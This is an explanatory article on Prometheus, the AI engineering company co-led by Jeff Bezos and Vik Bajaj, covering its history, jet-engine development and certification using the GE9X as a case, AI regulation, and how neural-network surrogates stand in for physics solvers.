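# Jeff Bezos and Prometheus, the AI company for engineering

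## How Jeff Bezos became co-founder and co-chief executive

Prometheus is an artificial intelligence company that builds tools for designing, simulating and manufacturing physical products, from computer chips to jet engines. It operates from San Francisco, London and Zurich, and was called Project Prometheus until 2026. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, first invested in it in late 2024. He and Vik Bajaj, a scientist who had earlier helped start Google's life sciences business, now run it as co-founders and co-chief executives. Bezos had not been a chief executive since he left that post at Amazon in 2021.

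Engineers have done much of their work on computers for decades. They use computer-aided design (CAD) software to draw a product and store its exact shape. They also run simulations, in which a program solves the equations of physics numerically to compute how the design will behave, such as how hot a turbine blade gets or how far a bridge bends. Bezos and Bajaj want AI to do far more of the work of turning a first idea into a manufactured object. Their goal is what they call an "artificial general engineer", a set of AI tools that can do engineering work across many kinds of product. Bajaj told CNBC (2026) that engineers would be the ones using it, although the name suggests a replacement for them.

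The usual comparison is with large language models, the AI models trained mainly on text, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT. Hoffman (2026), in *Jeff Bezos raises $12B for AI that builds things*, summed up the plan as doing for engineering and manufacturing what such models have done for text. Bajaj cautioned that nobody builds a bridge or a jet engine through words alone. Engineers work with shapes, assemblies, and forces that vary through an object and over time, and he said the company had needed new methods to handle them. The word "general" may be the most ambitious part of the name. 宇航猿 (2026), in *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI”*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark, quoted an unnamed early researcher at the company who thinks there is no such thing as a single general engineer.

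### Bajaj and the start at Foresite Labs

Bajaj was born in Canada in about 1977. He studied biochemistry at the University of Pennsylvania and earned a doctorate in physical chemistry at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He then did research at Berkeley, where his work on magnetic resonance, the physics behind MRI scanners, won a prize in 2013. In March of that year he co-founded a life sciences group inside Google X, Google's laboratory for long-shot projects. The group became Verily in 2015, and Bajaj was its chief science officer until October 2016. According to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Jeff Bezos is reportedly becoming a CEO again*, he also worked closely with Google's co-founder Sergey Brin on other Google X projects, including the self-driving car that became Waymo.

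He moved from Verily to Grail, which develops blood tests for early signs of cancer, again as chief science officer. In October 2017 he joined the investment firm Foresite Capital. In 2018 he co-founded Foresite Labs, an incubator that sets up new companies and supports them through their first years, and became its chief executive. In 2023 he co-founded Xaira Therapeutics, which uses AI to look for new drugs.

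Bajaj had worked mostly in biotechnology. He came into contact with drones and cars at Google X, but he had not spent his career on engines or chip factories. He did have experience starting companies that needed a lot of science and money before they had much to sell.

Prometheus began as another of these. 宇航猿 reports that it took shape at Foresite Labs in 2024 under the name FL2024-008 INC. The name looks like a serial number made up of the incubator's initials, the year and a running count, so the company was probably registered before anyone had chosen a proper name for it.

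The project does not seem to have had settled leaders either. Late in 2024 Bajaj approached two AI researchers, Anandkumar and Jenik, about leading it. The offer letter included a 35% stake and more than $2 billion in committed funding rounds, and it named Bezos as an investor, according to AsiaOne's *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus* (2026), a Reuters story based on an interview with the pair and documents the agency saw. A stake that size is closer to what founders hold than to what hired managers receive, so Bajaj was in effect looking for co-founders.

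Anandkumar and Jenik walked away and started their own company, Accelerated Understanding. On 25 August 2026 they presented an AI model they had built there, which is meant to take in and produce amounts of data that might be too large for a single computer. By their account, Bezos's money was already part of the pitch at the end of 2024, and Bajaj was offering the leadership to other people.

### From investor to executive

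Bezos gives a similar account. He told CNBC in June 2026 that he started with Bajaj in late 2024 as a "founding investor". As he watched the work, he became so impressed by it and what it might lead to that he decided he could not stay on the sidelines. He did not say when he changed roles, but it must have been between that first investment and November 2025, when the press found out.

By then he had been out of day-to-day management for about four years. In February 2021 he told Amazon's staff in a letter, printed by Fortune (2021), that he would step down as chief executive. Andy Jassy succeeded him that July, and Bezos stayed on as executive chairman. In the letter he called his work "meaningful and fun", and he did not seem tired of running things. He gave his warmest praise to Amazon's record of invention, a subject he has raised in nearly everything he has since said about Prometheus.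 At Blue Origin, his space company, his only title had been founder. GeekWire took his new title at Prometheus as a sign that he wanted to be more directly involved.

The New York Times broke the news on 17 November 2025, citing three people familiar with the company. It reported that the company had $6.2 billion in funding, partly from Bezos, and planned to apply AI to engineering and manufacturing in computers, aerospace and cars. Lichtenberg wrote the same day that it was hard to find out even when the company had started or where it would be based, and took Bajaj's titles from his LinkedIn profile. The company's LinkedIn page carried the phrase "AI for the physical economy". Hoffman later recalled that Elon Musk had called Bezos a "copycat" on X.

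Some of what reporters wrote to fill the gaps has turned out to be wrong. The Times had said that the technology fitted Bezos's interest in taking people into space, and Semafor's *Jeff Bezos launching AI startup* (2025) repeated the point. Lichtenberg went further and described the company as working closely with Blue Origin. Bezos has since said that the two have no corporate tie, though he sees Blue Origin as a natural customer.

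A more persistent mistake was the belief that Prometheus built robots. According to GeekWire (2026), it came partly from journalists who had gone through the LinkedIn profiles of the company's hires. Bezos corrected it on 20 May 2026, during a CNBC interview at Blue Origin's site in Florida. When the interviewer, Andrew Ross Sorkin, described the startup as being really about AI robotics, Bezos interrupted to say "we have nothing to do with robotics". He said the company was developing an artificial general engineer and compared its tools to "a very, very modern version" of CAD, though he warned that he was oversimplifying a good deal. He added that he had become co-chief executive because the idea excited him so much.

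The correction applies to what Prometheus itself makes. Its customers could well use the tools to design robots or whole factories, as Bezos acknowledged three weeks later in an interview for Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026).

### The public launch and the shared job

That interview was part of the company's public launch on 11 June 2026, when Bezos and Bajaj also spoke to CNBC and Semafor and announced a $12 billion funding round. By then the company had dropped "Project" from its name. Bezos told CNBC that they had chosen to talk because the story was leaking out and people believed that Prometheus was making robots or "world models" (AI models that predict how an environment will change, often used to train robots). He said that people are curious about a company that raises so much money, and that they will fill the void with nonsense if it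 tells them nothing.

In the launch interviews, Bezos said that he and Bajaj talk several times a day and both take part in practically every decision. They do not split the work, as co-chief executives commonly do, with one taking, for example, the research and the other the business. He described them both as "jacks of all trades", which he thinks a company at this stage needs, and said that he had been one at Amazon too, where he was the only chief executive.

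When the interviewer, David Faber, asked Bajaj whether the partnership was working, Bajaj said it was, and Bezos jokingly offered to leave the room so that Faber could get a candid answer. The public evidence on this is weak because all of it comes from the two partners, usually sitting side by side. Neither told Faber what happens when they disagree. They are not in the same position if they do, because Bezos was the largest backer of the $6.2 billion round, Axios reported, and he also invested in the next one.

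Bajaj said of the partnership that he and Bezos had both been thinking about the problem for a long time, from different perspectives, and that they shared Bezos's obsession with the customer. Prometheus's customers are engineers, so its staff have to learn how engineers work, what holds them up and what they would like to build.

### What "co-founder" means here

Accounts differ somewhat on who founded Prometheus. Slashdot's *Bezos Returns To CEO Role With AI Startup Project Prometheus*, a summary of the Times report, credits Bezos with founding the company and calls Bajaj his co-founder. The history at Foresite Labs suggests that Bajaj's incubator set up the company and Bezos then came in as an investor.

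"Co-founder" has no fixed legal meaning. A company's leaders agree on who holds the title, and it generally goes to people who were there at the beginning and without whom the company would not have got going. Bezos has a good claim to it by that standard. He invested within months of the company's start, and the offer to Anandkumar and Jenik carried his name when the company must have had little else to show them. He also describes the artificial general engineer as something that "we've been working on since late 2024", so by his account he has been part of the project since he first invested.

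The record does not support the idea that Bezos thought of the company or worked there from its first day, as the word "co-founder" might imply. His own phrase, "founding investor", describes his part in 2024 more exactly, and he took on a management role later.

### Why he went back to work

Bezos gives two kinds of reasons for taking the job. The first is economic. He told CNBC that societies get richer through invention, with examples ranging from the plough to the steam engine to the solar cell. If so, tools that shorten the time between having an idea and manufacturing the result should make societies' wealth grow faster, and he sees Prometheus as an attempt to build such tools.

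Bezos likes to use jet engines to illustrate how slow engineering can be. He told Axios that a customer who asks a manufacturer for the same engine with 10% more thrust may be asking for a ten-year programme, and he attributed this to the complexity of the machine, not laziness or incompetence. He wants to make that cycle at least ten times faster. He told Semafor he hoped that a job that now takes 100 engineers ten years might take ten engineers one year. These figures are targets, and on launch day he presented no finished product. He said only that the company had run some simulations much faster than traditional methods allow, according to its own internal benchmarks.

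He held this view of invention before the public knew about his new job. At a technology conference in Turin in the autumn of 2025, he said that "civilizational abundance" comes from inventions, as Lichtenberg reported. He also said there that AI was in an "industrial bubble", a period in which investors fund nearly everything and have trouble telling good ideas from bad ones. So he does not appear to have returned to work believing that every well-funded AI company would succeed. He still expected enormous benefits to society, and compared the situation to the biotechnology bubble of the 1990s, which ruined many companies but produced drugs that saved lives.

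The other reason is that he enjoys the work, in a way. He told CNBC that running Prometheus is a grind, "but it's a good grind", and he called it "type two fun", meaning something enjoyable mostly in retrospect. His example was climbing a mountain.

A founder announcing a funding round could be expected to talk like this, so his statement about his time is probably more telling. He said Prometheus takes up most of it, and that Blue Origin and the AI work at Amazon also take up a good share. That is a considerable commitment from someone who could have remained an investor, although again there is only his word for it. He gave Sorkin the same explanation in May, before the launch, so he has at least been consistent.

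### The Semafor talk of November 2026

On 17 November 2026, a year to the day after the Times report, Bezos and Bajaj spoke together for 32 minutes at Semafor's Silicon Valley & The World conference in Menlo Park, California. Bezos said again that the work had been moving too fast for him to sit and watch. He also repeated that the company was not making robots, and added that it was not making a conversational language model either. He now described what it does make as "AI for atoms". *Such A Funny Idea* (Tiarsmith, 2026) quotes that phrase, along with his claim that the tools had designed analog chips and radios in 12 hours. When asked about merging Prometheus with Amazon and Blue Origin, he said he had nothing to announce.

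The company had about 250 employees by then, according to 宇航猿, up from about 150 at the launch. In June Bezos had promised "early product rollouts" but declined to give a timetable. In November the company still had no public release date, and its home page showed little more than its logo.

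## How a complex product is designed, tested and approved

Most complex products go through the same stages. A company decides what the product must do, chooses a basic concept, designs the parts, simulates them, builds and tests prototypes, gets a regulator's approval if it is legally required, and starts production. The stages overlap, and a bad result at any stage can send engineers back to an earlier one.

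Most stages in the development of the GE9X, a recent jet engine, have public dates. The GE9X is the largest commercial aircraft engine in the world. GE Aerospace, an American company, developed it for the Boeing 777X, a long-haul airliner with two engines. GE began testing technology for the engine around 2011, and no airline is flying it yet.

### From requirements to a finished design

The design of an aircraft engine begins with a negotiation over what the engine must do. The aircraft maker wants a certain thrust, weight, fuel consumption and price, airlines want an engine that rarely needs repair, and safety rules set minimum standards. Engineers from the aircraft maker and the engine maker turn these demands into measurable requirements. GE designed the GE9X to use 10% less fuel than the earlier GE90-115B for the same thrust, according to GE Aerospace's *GE9X Engine Achieves FAA Certification*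 (2020). If no engine could meet every requirement, the companies have to relax one, for instance by accepting more weight.

A fairly small team then chooses the concept: how wide the fan is, how far the engine compresses the air, and how hot the burning gas gets. These choices can conflict, since hotter gas makes better use of the fuel but wears out the turbine sooner. GE chose a fan 134 inches (3.4 metres) across, a compressor that raises the air pressure 27-fold, and ceramic composite parts in the combustor and turbine, according to GE Aerospace's *Start your engine…testing begins on first GE9X engine* (2016). The team produces a layout and predicts its thrust and fuel use. If the predictions miss the requirements, it tries another layout. GE announced its studies in February 2012 and Boeing selected the engine in March 2013, according to Aviation Week's *The GE9X Timeline* (2021).

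In detailed design, specialists in airflow, heat, vibration, materials and manufacturing decide the exact shape and material of every part. Many of them work at other companies. IHI in Japan, MTU in Germany and two Safran companies took part in the GE9X, and GE's subsidiary Avio Aero designed the gearbox that drives the pumps and other accessories. Avio Aero's engineers ran nine accessories from ten axles, whereas the GE90 had needed eleven axles for eight accessories. This saved weight and parts, and required what GE Aerospace called "complex optimization studies". Designing a jet engine involves many small problems like this one. A part that turns out too heavy, too weak or impossible to make goes back to its designer, and sometimes the parts around it have to be redesigned too.

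Engineers run simulations alongside this work. An engineer takes the shape from the CAD file, adds the material's properties and the expected loads and temperatures, and gets a map of stress, heat or airflow. If the simulation shows a blade getting too hot, the designer changes the blade and somebody runs the simulation again. Setting up a single simulation often takes days to weeks, 宇航猿 reports, which limits how many versions a team can try. Prometheus hopes to speed up this loop with neural networks that predict a simulation's result in far less time. Bajaj does not expect CAD to disappear, because aircraft and engine manufacturers keep the master record of their designs in it.

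GE finalised the design about six months before the first complete engine ran in March 2016, so around September 2015. That was about three years and seven months after it announced its studies.

### Prototypes, tests and the certificate

GE began testing components in about 2011, before the design was finished. It later put ceramic parts into an older engine and ran them for 1,800 cycles while feeding in dust and debris. A cycle is one run from start-up to high power and back, which wears an engine roughly as a flight does.

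The first complete GE9X ran for 167 hours and went through 89 starts, according to Aerospace Manufacturing and Design's *GE Aviation completes GE9X ground testing* (2016). Test engineers measured its temperatures, airflow, mechanical soundness and performance. They can compare these measurements with the simulation, and where the two disagree, either the design or the simulation needs correcting. GE ran this engine unusually early so it could use what it learned in the engines for the official tests.

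Those tests began in May 2017. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an engine's design before airlines can use it. The manufacturer runs the tests and submits the results, and the FAA decides whether they meet its rules. According to GE Aerospace's *GE9X continues march toward certification*, GE had to show, among other things, how the engine coped with ice, water and crosswinds, and tested it at sites in Ohio, Winnipeg and California. GE also flew the engine 72 times under the wing of a Boeing 747.

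In 2019 the tests showed that some of the stators, the fixed vanes between the compressor's spinning rows of blades, were not durable enough. GE redesigned them, and certification testing stopped for several months, according to Aviation Week's *GE9X Engine For Boeing 777X Earns FAA Certification*. In 2016 GE had expected to receive its certificate in 2018. The FAA granted it in September 2020, so the stators explain only part of the delay.

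| Stage of the GE9X programme | Dates | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Announced studies to finished design | February 2012 to about September 2015 | 3 years 7 months |
| Building the first complete engine | About September 2015 to March 2016 | 6 months |
| Early engine tests | March 2016 to May 2017 | 1 year 2 months |
| Certification | May 2017 to September 2020 | 3 years 4 months |
| Certificate to airline service | September 2020 to 2027, as planned in September 2026 | More than 6 years |

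The stages up to the certificate add up to eight years and seven months. The last row includes Boeing's work on the aircraft, so it does not measure the engine alone.

Every engine produced has to match the certified design. Suppliers set up their casting, forging, welding and machining, and GE puts each finished engine through an acceptance test. Bajaj spoke of "many hundreds of thousands of processes" in manufacturing something as complicated as an engine. If a supplier cannot make a part accurately enough, or the part shows signs of early wear, it goes back to the designers.

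That happened to the GE9X years after it was certified. In February 2026, GE said it was looking into a seal between the front and rear sections of the engine, which testing had shown to be less durable than expected. By September it had redesigned the seal and was shipping engines with the new one, but the FAA still had to certify the part, according to a Reuters report published by KSL, *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X*. In the same report, GE's finance chief said the seal would not delay the aircraft's entry into service in 2027. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, announced further delays and blamed them on the engine's pending approval, according to the German trade article *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X*. Each company has an interest in how the public sees the delay. In late November, Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?*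 reported that the aircraft's certification was heading for another delay.

### Could ten years become one?

Bezos wants to speed up what he calls the "dream build loop" tenfold. In a launch-day interview, transcribed as CNBC's *Prometheus Co-Founders and Co-CEOs Jeff Bezos and Vik Bajaj Speak* (2026), he gave the example of a thousand people working for more than ten years on a new generation of jet engine. He asked what would happen if they could do it in five years, or two, or one. When Faber asked whether the ten years could really shrink to one, Bezos and Bajaj both said yes. Bajaj imagined new generations of engines arriving months apart.

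Their starting figure is about right, judging by the GE9X. Bezos's other example, an existing engine with 10% more thrust, also makes sense. An engine gets its thrust by throwing air backwards, so to produce more it must move more air or throw it faster. A bigger fan needs a bigger casing and more room under the wing, and a hotter core shortens the life of the turbine. Manufacturers do sell one engine at several thrust ratings, set in its control software, but only within the margin the designers left.

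The difficulty is in the arithmetic of the stages. The following calculation is illustrative and does not describe any real engine. Suppose a programme takes ten years, with three years of design and seven years of everything else: prototypes, tests, certification and preparing for production. If AI makes the design work *s* times faster and changes nothing else, the total time in years is

T = 3/s + 7

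If design is ten times faster, T is 0.3 + 7, or 7.3 years, so the whole programme is only about 1.4 times faster. Even if design took no time, the programme would still take seven years. To finish in one year with design ten times faster, the company would also have to do the other seven years of work ten times faster, in 0.7 years.

The result is similar for the GE9X. Its design took about 43 months, and the remaining work up to the certificate took about 60. Had GE designed it ten times faster, the total would have fallen from eight years and seven months to about five years and four months. Certification alone took more than three times as long as the one year the founders have in mind for the whole process. This calculation is simplified because it treats the stages as separate, whereas GE was already testing components while it designed the engine.

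Bezos and Bajaj describe a role for AI beyond faster design. Bajaj called the path from design to manufacturing a single "end-to-end" problem for AI, and Bezos said that engineers would need to simulate all of the physics, and even the manufacturing processes, on a computer. Axios described the company as using AI on the steps before production, such as prototyping. The calculation therefore doesn't refute Bezos and Bajaj, but it shows how much they would have to demonstrate outside design. The designs that the company says its system completed in 12 hours relate mainly to the first three years of the example.

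The later stages could probably be shortened more than one might think. GE Aerospace reported that the GE9X's test engines ran for just under 5,000 hours for certification. The campaign used nine engines over 40 months, so each engine averaged the equivalent of about 23 days of continuous running. The rest of the time presumably went on building the engines, fitting them with sensors, taking them apart to inspect them, waiting for the right conditions and redesigning what had failed. Better predictions could remove some of that work, especially the redesigns. If design became ten times faster and everything else twice as fast, the illustrative programme would take 3.8 years.

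The faults in the GE9X, however, are a reason for caution about the redesigns. Neither the stators nor the seal was durable enough. GE must have analysed both parts before making them, but it still needed physical tests to find the problem. Wear builds up over thousands of cycles and depends on dirt, tiny cracks and small differences between parts, which are hard to simulate. A tool that reliably predicted such failures would save engine makers a great deal of time, but Prometheus has not published evidence that its tools can do this.

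Bezos told CNBC that change would come "piece by piece" and would be very significant over about ten years. He also said that Prometheus's success was "not a done deal".

### When a regulator accepts a simulation

Certification would be the hardest stage to shorten with computing alone. 宇航猿 argues that a company cannot avoid review by the FAA or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by adding computing power. A chatbot that makes something up may produce bad marketing copy, but a similar error in an engineering model could burst a valve or destroy a rocket on the launch pad.

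Both agencies accept simulations, within limits. Part 33 of the FAA's regulations, which covers engines, requires some tests on a real engine. The manufacturer must run one through an endurance test of at least 150 hours. It must also show that if a blade breaks off at full speed, the engine will contain the damage without catching fire or tearing loose from its mounts. The rules prescribe two tests for this, one for a fan or compressor blade and one for a turbine blade. The manufacturer may use analysis in place of the test that would unbalance the engine less, but it must show that the analysis is equivalent to the test.

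The FAA lets manufacturers rely more on analysis where a test would be impractical or where engineers have long experience with the method. Manufacturers may use validated analysis to help set the number of flights after which an airline must retire a turbine disc. For the structure of large aircraft, they may rely on analysis only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. The FAA also accepts a computer model in place of some seat crash tests, once the manufacturer has checked it against physical tests.

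In each case, somebody has to compare the simulation with reality before it can be trusted. This suits gradual improvements to familiar designs. It may suit Prometheus less well, because an AI tool would be most valuable where it found shapes that no engineer had tried, and the FAA has the least experience with those shapes. A manufacturer could still gain by searching thousands of designs on a computer and doing the required physical tests on only the best.

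The FDA set out its approach to simulations of medical devices in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). A company must first state what question the simulation answers and how it will use the result. It then assesses the risk, based on how much the decision depends on the simulation and how badly a wrong answer could hurt patients. The greater the risk, the more evidence the company should provide that the simulation is right. Makers of implants, for example, commonly use simulations to show how much a device would heat up inside an MRI scanner, because they can't safely test this on patients.

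This guidance covers models built on physical principles, but not those that only learn patterns from data. A neural network trained to imitate a solver does not clearly belong to either group. A cautious company would probably use the network to find a good design and then run the conventional solver to produce the evidence for the FDA.

In December 2022, Congress removed the legal requirement to test drugs on animals and named computer models among the possible alternatives. In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance on using AI to support claims about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It proposed a similar procedure, in which the company defines what the model will be used for, assesses the risk and shows that the model is credible for that use. Companies must still run human trials, which usually take years, to show that a new drug is safe and works.

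### Who answers for a faulty design

The company that applies for the certificate is responsible for the design, whatever software its engineers used. An applicant to the FAA must show that the design meets every applicable rule and sign a statement that it has complied. It must later report certain kinds of failure, and the FAA can order the engine's owners to correct a dangerous fault. American states generally require a licensed engineer to seal the plans for a bridge and take personal responsibility for them. Most states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers from licensing, so responsibility for an engine or a car rests mainly with the company.

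A certificate does not necessarily protect the company from lawsuits. American courts generally hold manufacturers liable when a defect in a product's design injures someone. After a small aircraft crashed, a federal appeals court held in *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016) that federal aviation law did not bar such claims under state law, even though the FAA had certified the engine. For medical devices, however, the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that the FDA's premarket approval, its most demanding review of devices, blocks most claims under state law that an approved design was unsafe.

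It is less clear when the company that supplied the design software would have to pay. Licences for engineering software usually disclaim responsibility for the results and leave engineers to check them. A 2024 European Union directive on defective products explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. This may make software companies easier to sue, but a design tool is not part of the engine that fails, and courts have not yet decided how far responsibility extends.

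The manufacturer's liability also limits how much time AI can save. If a tool produces designs faster than engineers can check them, the manufacturer can either slow down to check each one or accept the risk of selling parts that none of its staff fully understands.

### Regulating AI tools or what people make with them

Faber also asked about regulation, because Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had published an essay that day calling for governments to get more involved in AI. Bezos pointed to a bridge outside the window and said he was glad of the engineering standards behind it. He also praised the rules for aircraft and drugs. He expected governments to apply similar rules to AI at some point, but thought they should "regulate the application level". He compared AI to knives, which nobody would think of outlawing even though people sometimes misuse them.

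This works fairly well for the products Prometheus talks about most. The FAA can judge a jet engine by its tests without knowing how engineers arrived at the shape of the blades. If the engine fails, its manufacturer can be held to account.

The best reply to Bezos concerns general-purpose AI. A regulator of applications sees only products whose makers seek approval, and someone who uses an AI model to design a weapon will not seek it. A general model can also serve a vast number of users at once, and its developers may not discover what it can do until after training. In such cases, the developer may be the only party a government can reach before the harm occurs. An artificial general engineer, if Prometheus built one, would also raise this problem, because a tool that could design any physical product could design dangerous ones.

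Many people who build AI now want governments to be able to act at that earlier point. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking the US government for ways to slow AI down if necessary. In September Amodei argued for slowing development itself and proposed a three-part plan for regulating the industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but objected to letting AI companies police themselves and noted that Amodei's own company was winning the race.

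Bezos's examples also lend some support to the case against him. *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* (Rao, 2026) reports that one of the pioneers of AI has argued that governments should approach it like other critical technologies, such as medicine or aviation. In aviation, the FAA approves a manufacturer's production system as well as its designs. It also expects developers of onboard aircraft software to prove that a programming tool is dependable if they want to rely on its output without checking it. If regulators applied the same rule to AI that designs parts, Prometheus's customers could use its tools freely as long as they checked all the output, but they would have to prove the tools dependable before they could save time by checking less.

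## How a neural network can replace a physics simulation

According to 宇航猿, Prometheus is building surrogate models, a unified multiphysics model, and AI agents that work with a new kind of CAD. Surrogate models are neural networks that replace a solver, the conventional program that runs a simulation. A multiphysics model covers several effects that interact, such as heat, stress and electromagnetism. Prometheus has not published the architecture of any of these, so this section explains methods published by other researchers. The company may use some of these methods or different ones.

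Together they would presumably automate the engineers' usual loop, with an agent redrawing a shape each time the surrogate predicts a problem. DEVELOP3D's *the prometheus question for cad* describes the company's mission as doing for physical engineering what AI coding agents have done for software. A coding agent can often test a program by running it for a few seconds, but an agent designing a turbine blade might have to wait hours for each simulation. It would get little done without a fast substitute for the solver.

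### What a solver does

Heat spreading through solid metal is one of the simplest cases. Physicists describe it with the heat equation:

∂T/∂t = α ∇²T

Here T is the temperature at a point, t is time, and α is a property of the material that sets how quickly heat spreads through it. The left side is the rate at which the temperature changes. The term ∇²T measures how much hotter the point's immediate surroundings are, on average, than the point itself. So a cool spot in hot metal warms up, and it warms faster if the difference is bigger.

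For a plain block, a mathematician can solve this equation on paper. For a turbine blade full of cooling channels nobody can, so engineers use a solver. The solver divides the blade into small cells, here cubes of side h, and gives each cell a single temperature. It then replaces the equation with a rule for each cell. Over a short time step Δt, a cell exchanges heat with the six cells that touch it:

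new T = T + (α Δt / h²) × (sum of the six neighbours' temperatures − 6T)

Suppose a cell and five of its neighbours are at 20 °C, the sixth neighbour is at 100 °C, and the factor α Δt / h² is 0.1. The second bracket comes to 200 − 120 = 80, so the cell warms by 8 degrees to 28 °C. Surface cells follow a different rule, which describes, for instance, how much heat the gas outside delivers. The solver updates every cell, advances one time step, and repeats until it has covered the period the engineer wants to study.

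The answer is approximate because the real temperature varies within each cell. Engineers check it by running the simulation again with smaller cells. If the answer hardly changes, the cells were small enough.

This check takes a lot of computation in three dimensions. A steel cube 10 cm across contains a million cells of 1 mm, and halving the cell size h raises that to eight million. The time step must also be divided by four, because the rule above becomes unstable and gives absurd temperatures if α Δt / h² exceeds 1/6. Ten minutes of heating then takes about 173,000 steps instead of about 43,000, so the whole calculation needs 8 × 4 = 32 times as much computation. Many solvers avoid the limit on the time step by solving the equations for all the cells together, which can bring the increase closer to eightfold.

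Huang and Stuart (2026) give a more general estimate in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, which compares solvers with neural networks. In three dimensions, the computation needed to reduce the error to ε grows roughly as (1/ε)^(3/q), where q measures how quickly the error falls as the cells shrink. With q = 2, which is typical of smooth regions, halving the error takes 2.8 times as much computation. Around complicated shapes q may be lower, and with q = 1 it takes eight times as much. In one test, they computed the airflow around individual cars. A single car required 22 million cells and 7,000 rounds of calculation, which ran for an hour and 47 minutes on 256 processor cores.

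### How a surrogate learns from a solver

To make a surrogate, engineers first run the solver many times on different shapes, materials or loads. Each run supplies one training example. The input is the description of the problem, and the output is whatever the engineers want to predict, such as the temperature everywhere in the part or only the highest temperature. The network contains a large number of adjustable values, called weights, and training changes them to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Huang and Stuart used this one:

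loss = (1/N) Σ ‖ûⱼ − uⱼ‖ / ‖uⱼ‖

N is the number of examples, uⱼ is the solver's result for example j, and ûⱼ is the network's prediction. The double bars stand for the overall size of a quantity across all the points where it has a value. A loss of 0.05 means the predictions are off by 5% on average. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats both steps many thousands of times. The engineers then test the network on examples they left out of training.

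They can also add a penalty for breaking the physical equation. For heat, with T̂ as the predicted temperature, the total would be:

loss + λ × average of (∂T̂/∂t − α ∇²T̂)²

The expression in the bracket is zero wherever the prediction obeys the heat equation exactly, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. In *Towards a Physics Foundation Model*, Wiesner, Gray and colleagues (2025) describe the penalty as a "soft constraint" that helps a network learn from less data. It is soft because the network can still break the equation a little if that lowers the rest of the loss. Some researchers train a network mainly on the penalty, for one problem at a time, with few or no examples from a solver. This seems to be a poor way to save time. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) note that such networks are orders of magnitude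 slower than ordinary solvers at straightforward simulations.

After training on a solver's results, the network makes a prediction in a single pass, without working through thousands of rounds of calculation. For something that changes over time, it usually predicts the next moment, uses that prediction as its new input, and repeats. Any error in an early step carries over into the later ones.

### Neural operators and graph networks

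An ordinary image-processing network can become tied to one grid of pixels. Engineers need predictions on coarse grids, fine grids and irregular ones. Neural operators address this by learning a relation between whole fields, such as from the material at every point to the temperature at every point, and they use a grid only to carry out the computation. The best-known kind is the Fourier neural operator. Leaving out a correction for sharp local changes, one layer of Huang and Stuart's version computes:

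v′ = v + σ(F⁻¹(R · Fv) + Wv)

The layer takes in a field v and produces a new field v′. The Fourier transform F splits the field into waves of different lengths. The layer multiplies the longer waves by learned weights R, discards the shorter ones, and uses F⁻¹ to turn the result back into a field. The term Wv applies learned weights separately at each point, and σ is a simple curved function that lets the network represent relations that aren't proportional. The network applies several of these layers in sequence.

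The heat equation shows why this design suits physics. The temperature pattern in a large uniform block can be treated as a sum of waves, each of which fades at its own steady rate, with short waves fading fastest. Multiplying each wave by the right number therefore gives the exact temperature at a later time, without any intermediate time steps. Airflow is harder because the waves affect one another, which the extra layers and the function σ are meant to handle.

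In 2024, Bajaj tried to recruit Anandkumar, who helped pioneer neural operators and whose own company's model uses them, according to AsiaOne. The offer letter would have put her in charge of the new company's scientific vision. This suggests Bajaj took neural operators seriously at the time, but it is not evidence of what Prometheus uses now.

Graph networks are the other common choice. They treat each cell or point of the mesh as a node and connect it to its neighbours. Each node i holds a list of values vᵢ, and one round of calculation works like this:

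mᵢⱼ = φ(vᵢ, vⱼ, eᵢⱼ)

vᵢ′ = vᵢ + ψ(vᵢ, Σⱼ mᵢⱼ)

Here eᵢⱼ describes the connection between two nodes, for example their distance and direction. A small neural network φ turns each pair of neighbours into a message m, and another small network ψ uses the sum of the messages to update the node. The formula would be the solver's rule for heat if φ gave the difference between two neighbouring temperatures and ψ multiplied the sum by α Δt / h². Training finds other functions that allow much longer steps.

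Graph networks can use the irregular meshes that engineers already make, with small cells around a sharp edge and large ones elsewhere. But information moves only one connection per round. If someone pushes on one end of a long beam, the other end responds almost at once, so the network needs many rounds or extra long-range connections to predict that response. A Fourier layer connects the whole object in one step but works most easily on regular grids. The two approaches have become more similar, and Huang and Stuart adapted the Fourier method to scattered points on the surface of a car.

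### When a surrogate pays for itself

A surrogate costs a lot before it makes its first useful prediction. Let S be the cost of one solver run, D the cost of all the runs that supply training examples, R the cost of training, and P the cost of one prediction. The surrogate breaks even after n uses, where

n = (D + R) / (S − P)

Suppose that one solver run takes 10 hours, and that the engineers need 2,000 runs for training and another 1,000 hours to train the network. The total is 2,000 × 10 + 1,000 = 21,000 hours, as long as 2,100 solver runs would take. If each prediction takes seconds, the predictions add little to that total. A team that wants to try 500 designs would do better to run the solver, which would take 5,000 hours. A team that wants to try 10,000 designs would need 100,000 hours with the solver, so the network cuts the total time nearly fivefold, even though each prediction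 might be 10,000 times faster than a solver run.

Nearly all of the computing in this example goes into the solver runs, which appears to be normal. In *Application of PDE emulators for a multi-material, multi-physics simulation problem*, a study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Oyen, Jones and colleagues (2026) write that producing the data generally takes more computing than training on it. Each of their simulations took 45 minutes on 224 processor cores, so the 3,850 they used for training took about 2,900 hours on that machine. They expect engineers to use a surrogate thousands of times for a design, and up to millions of times to find out how small manufacturing variations would affect a product. A surrogate used millions of times would easily save more computing than it took to create, but one used a few thousand times might only just do so.

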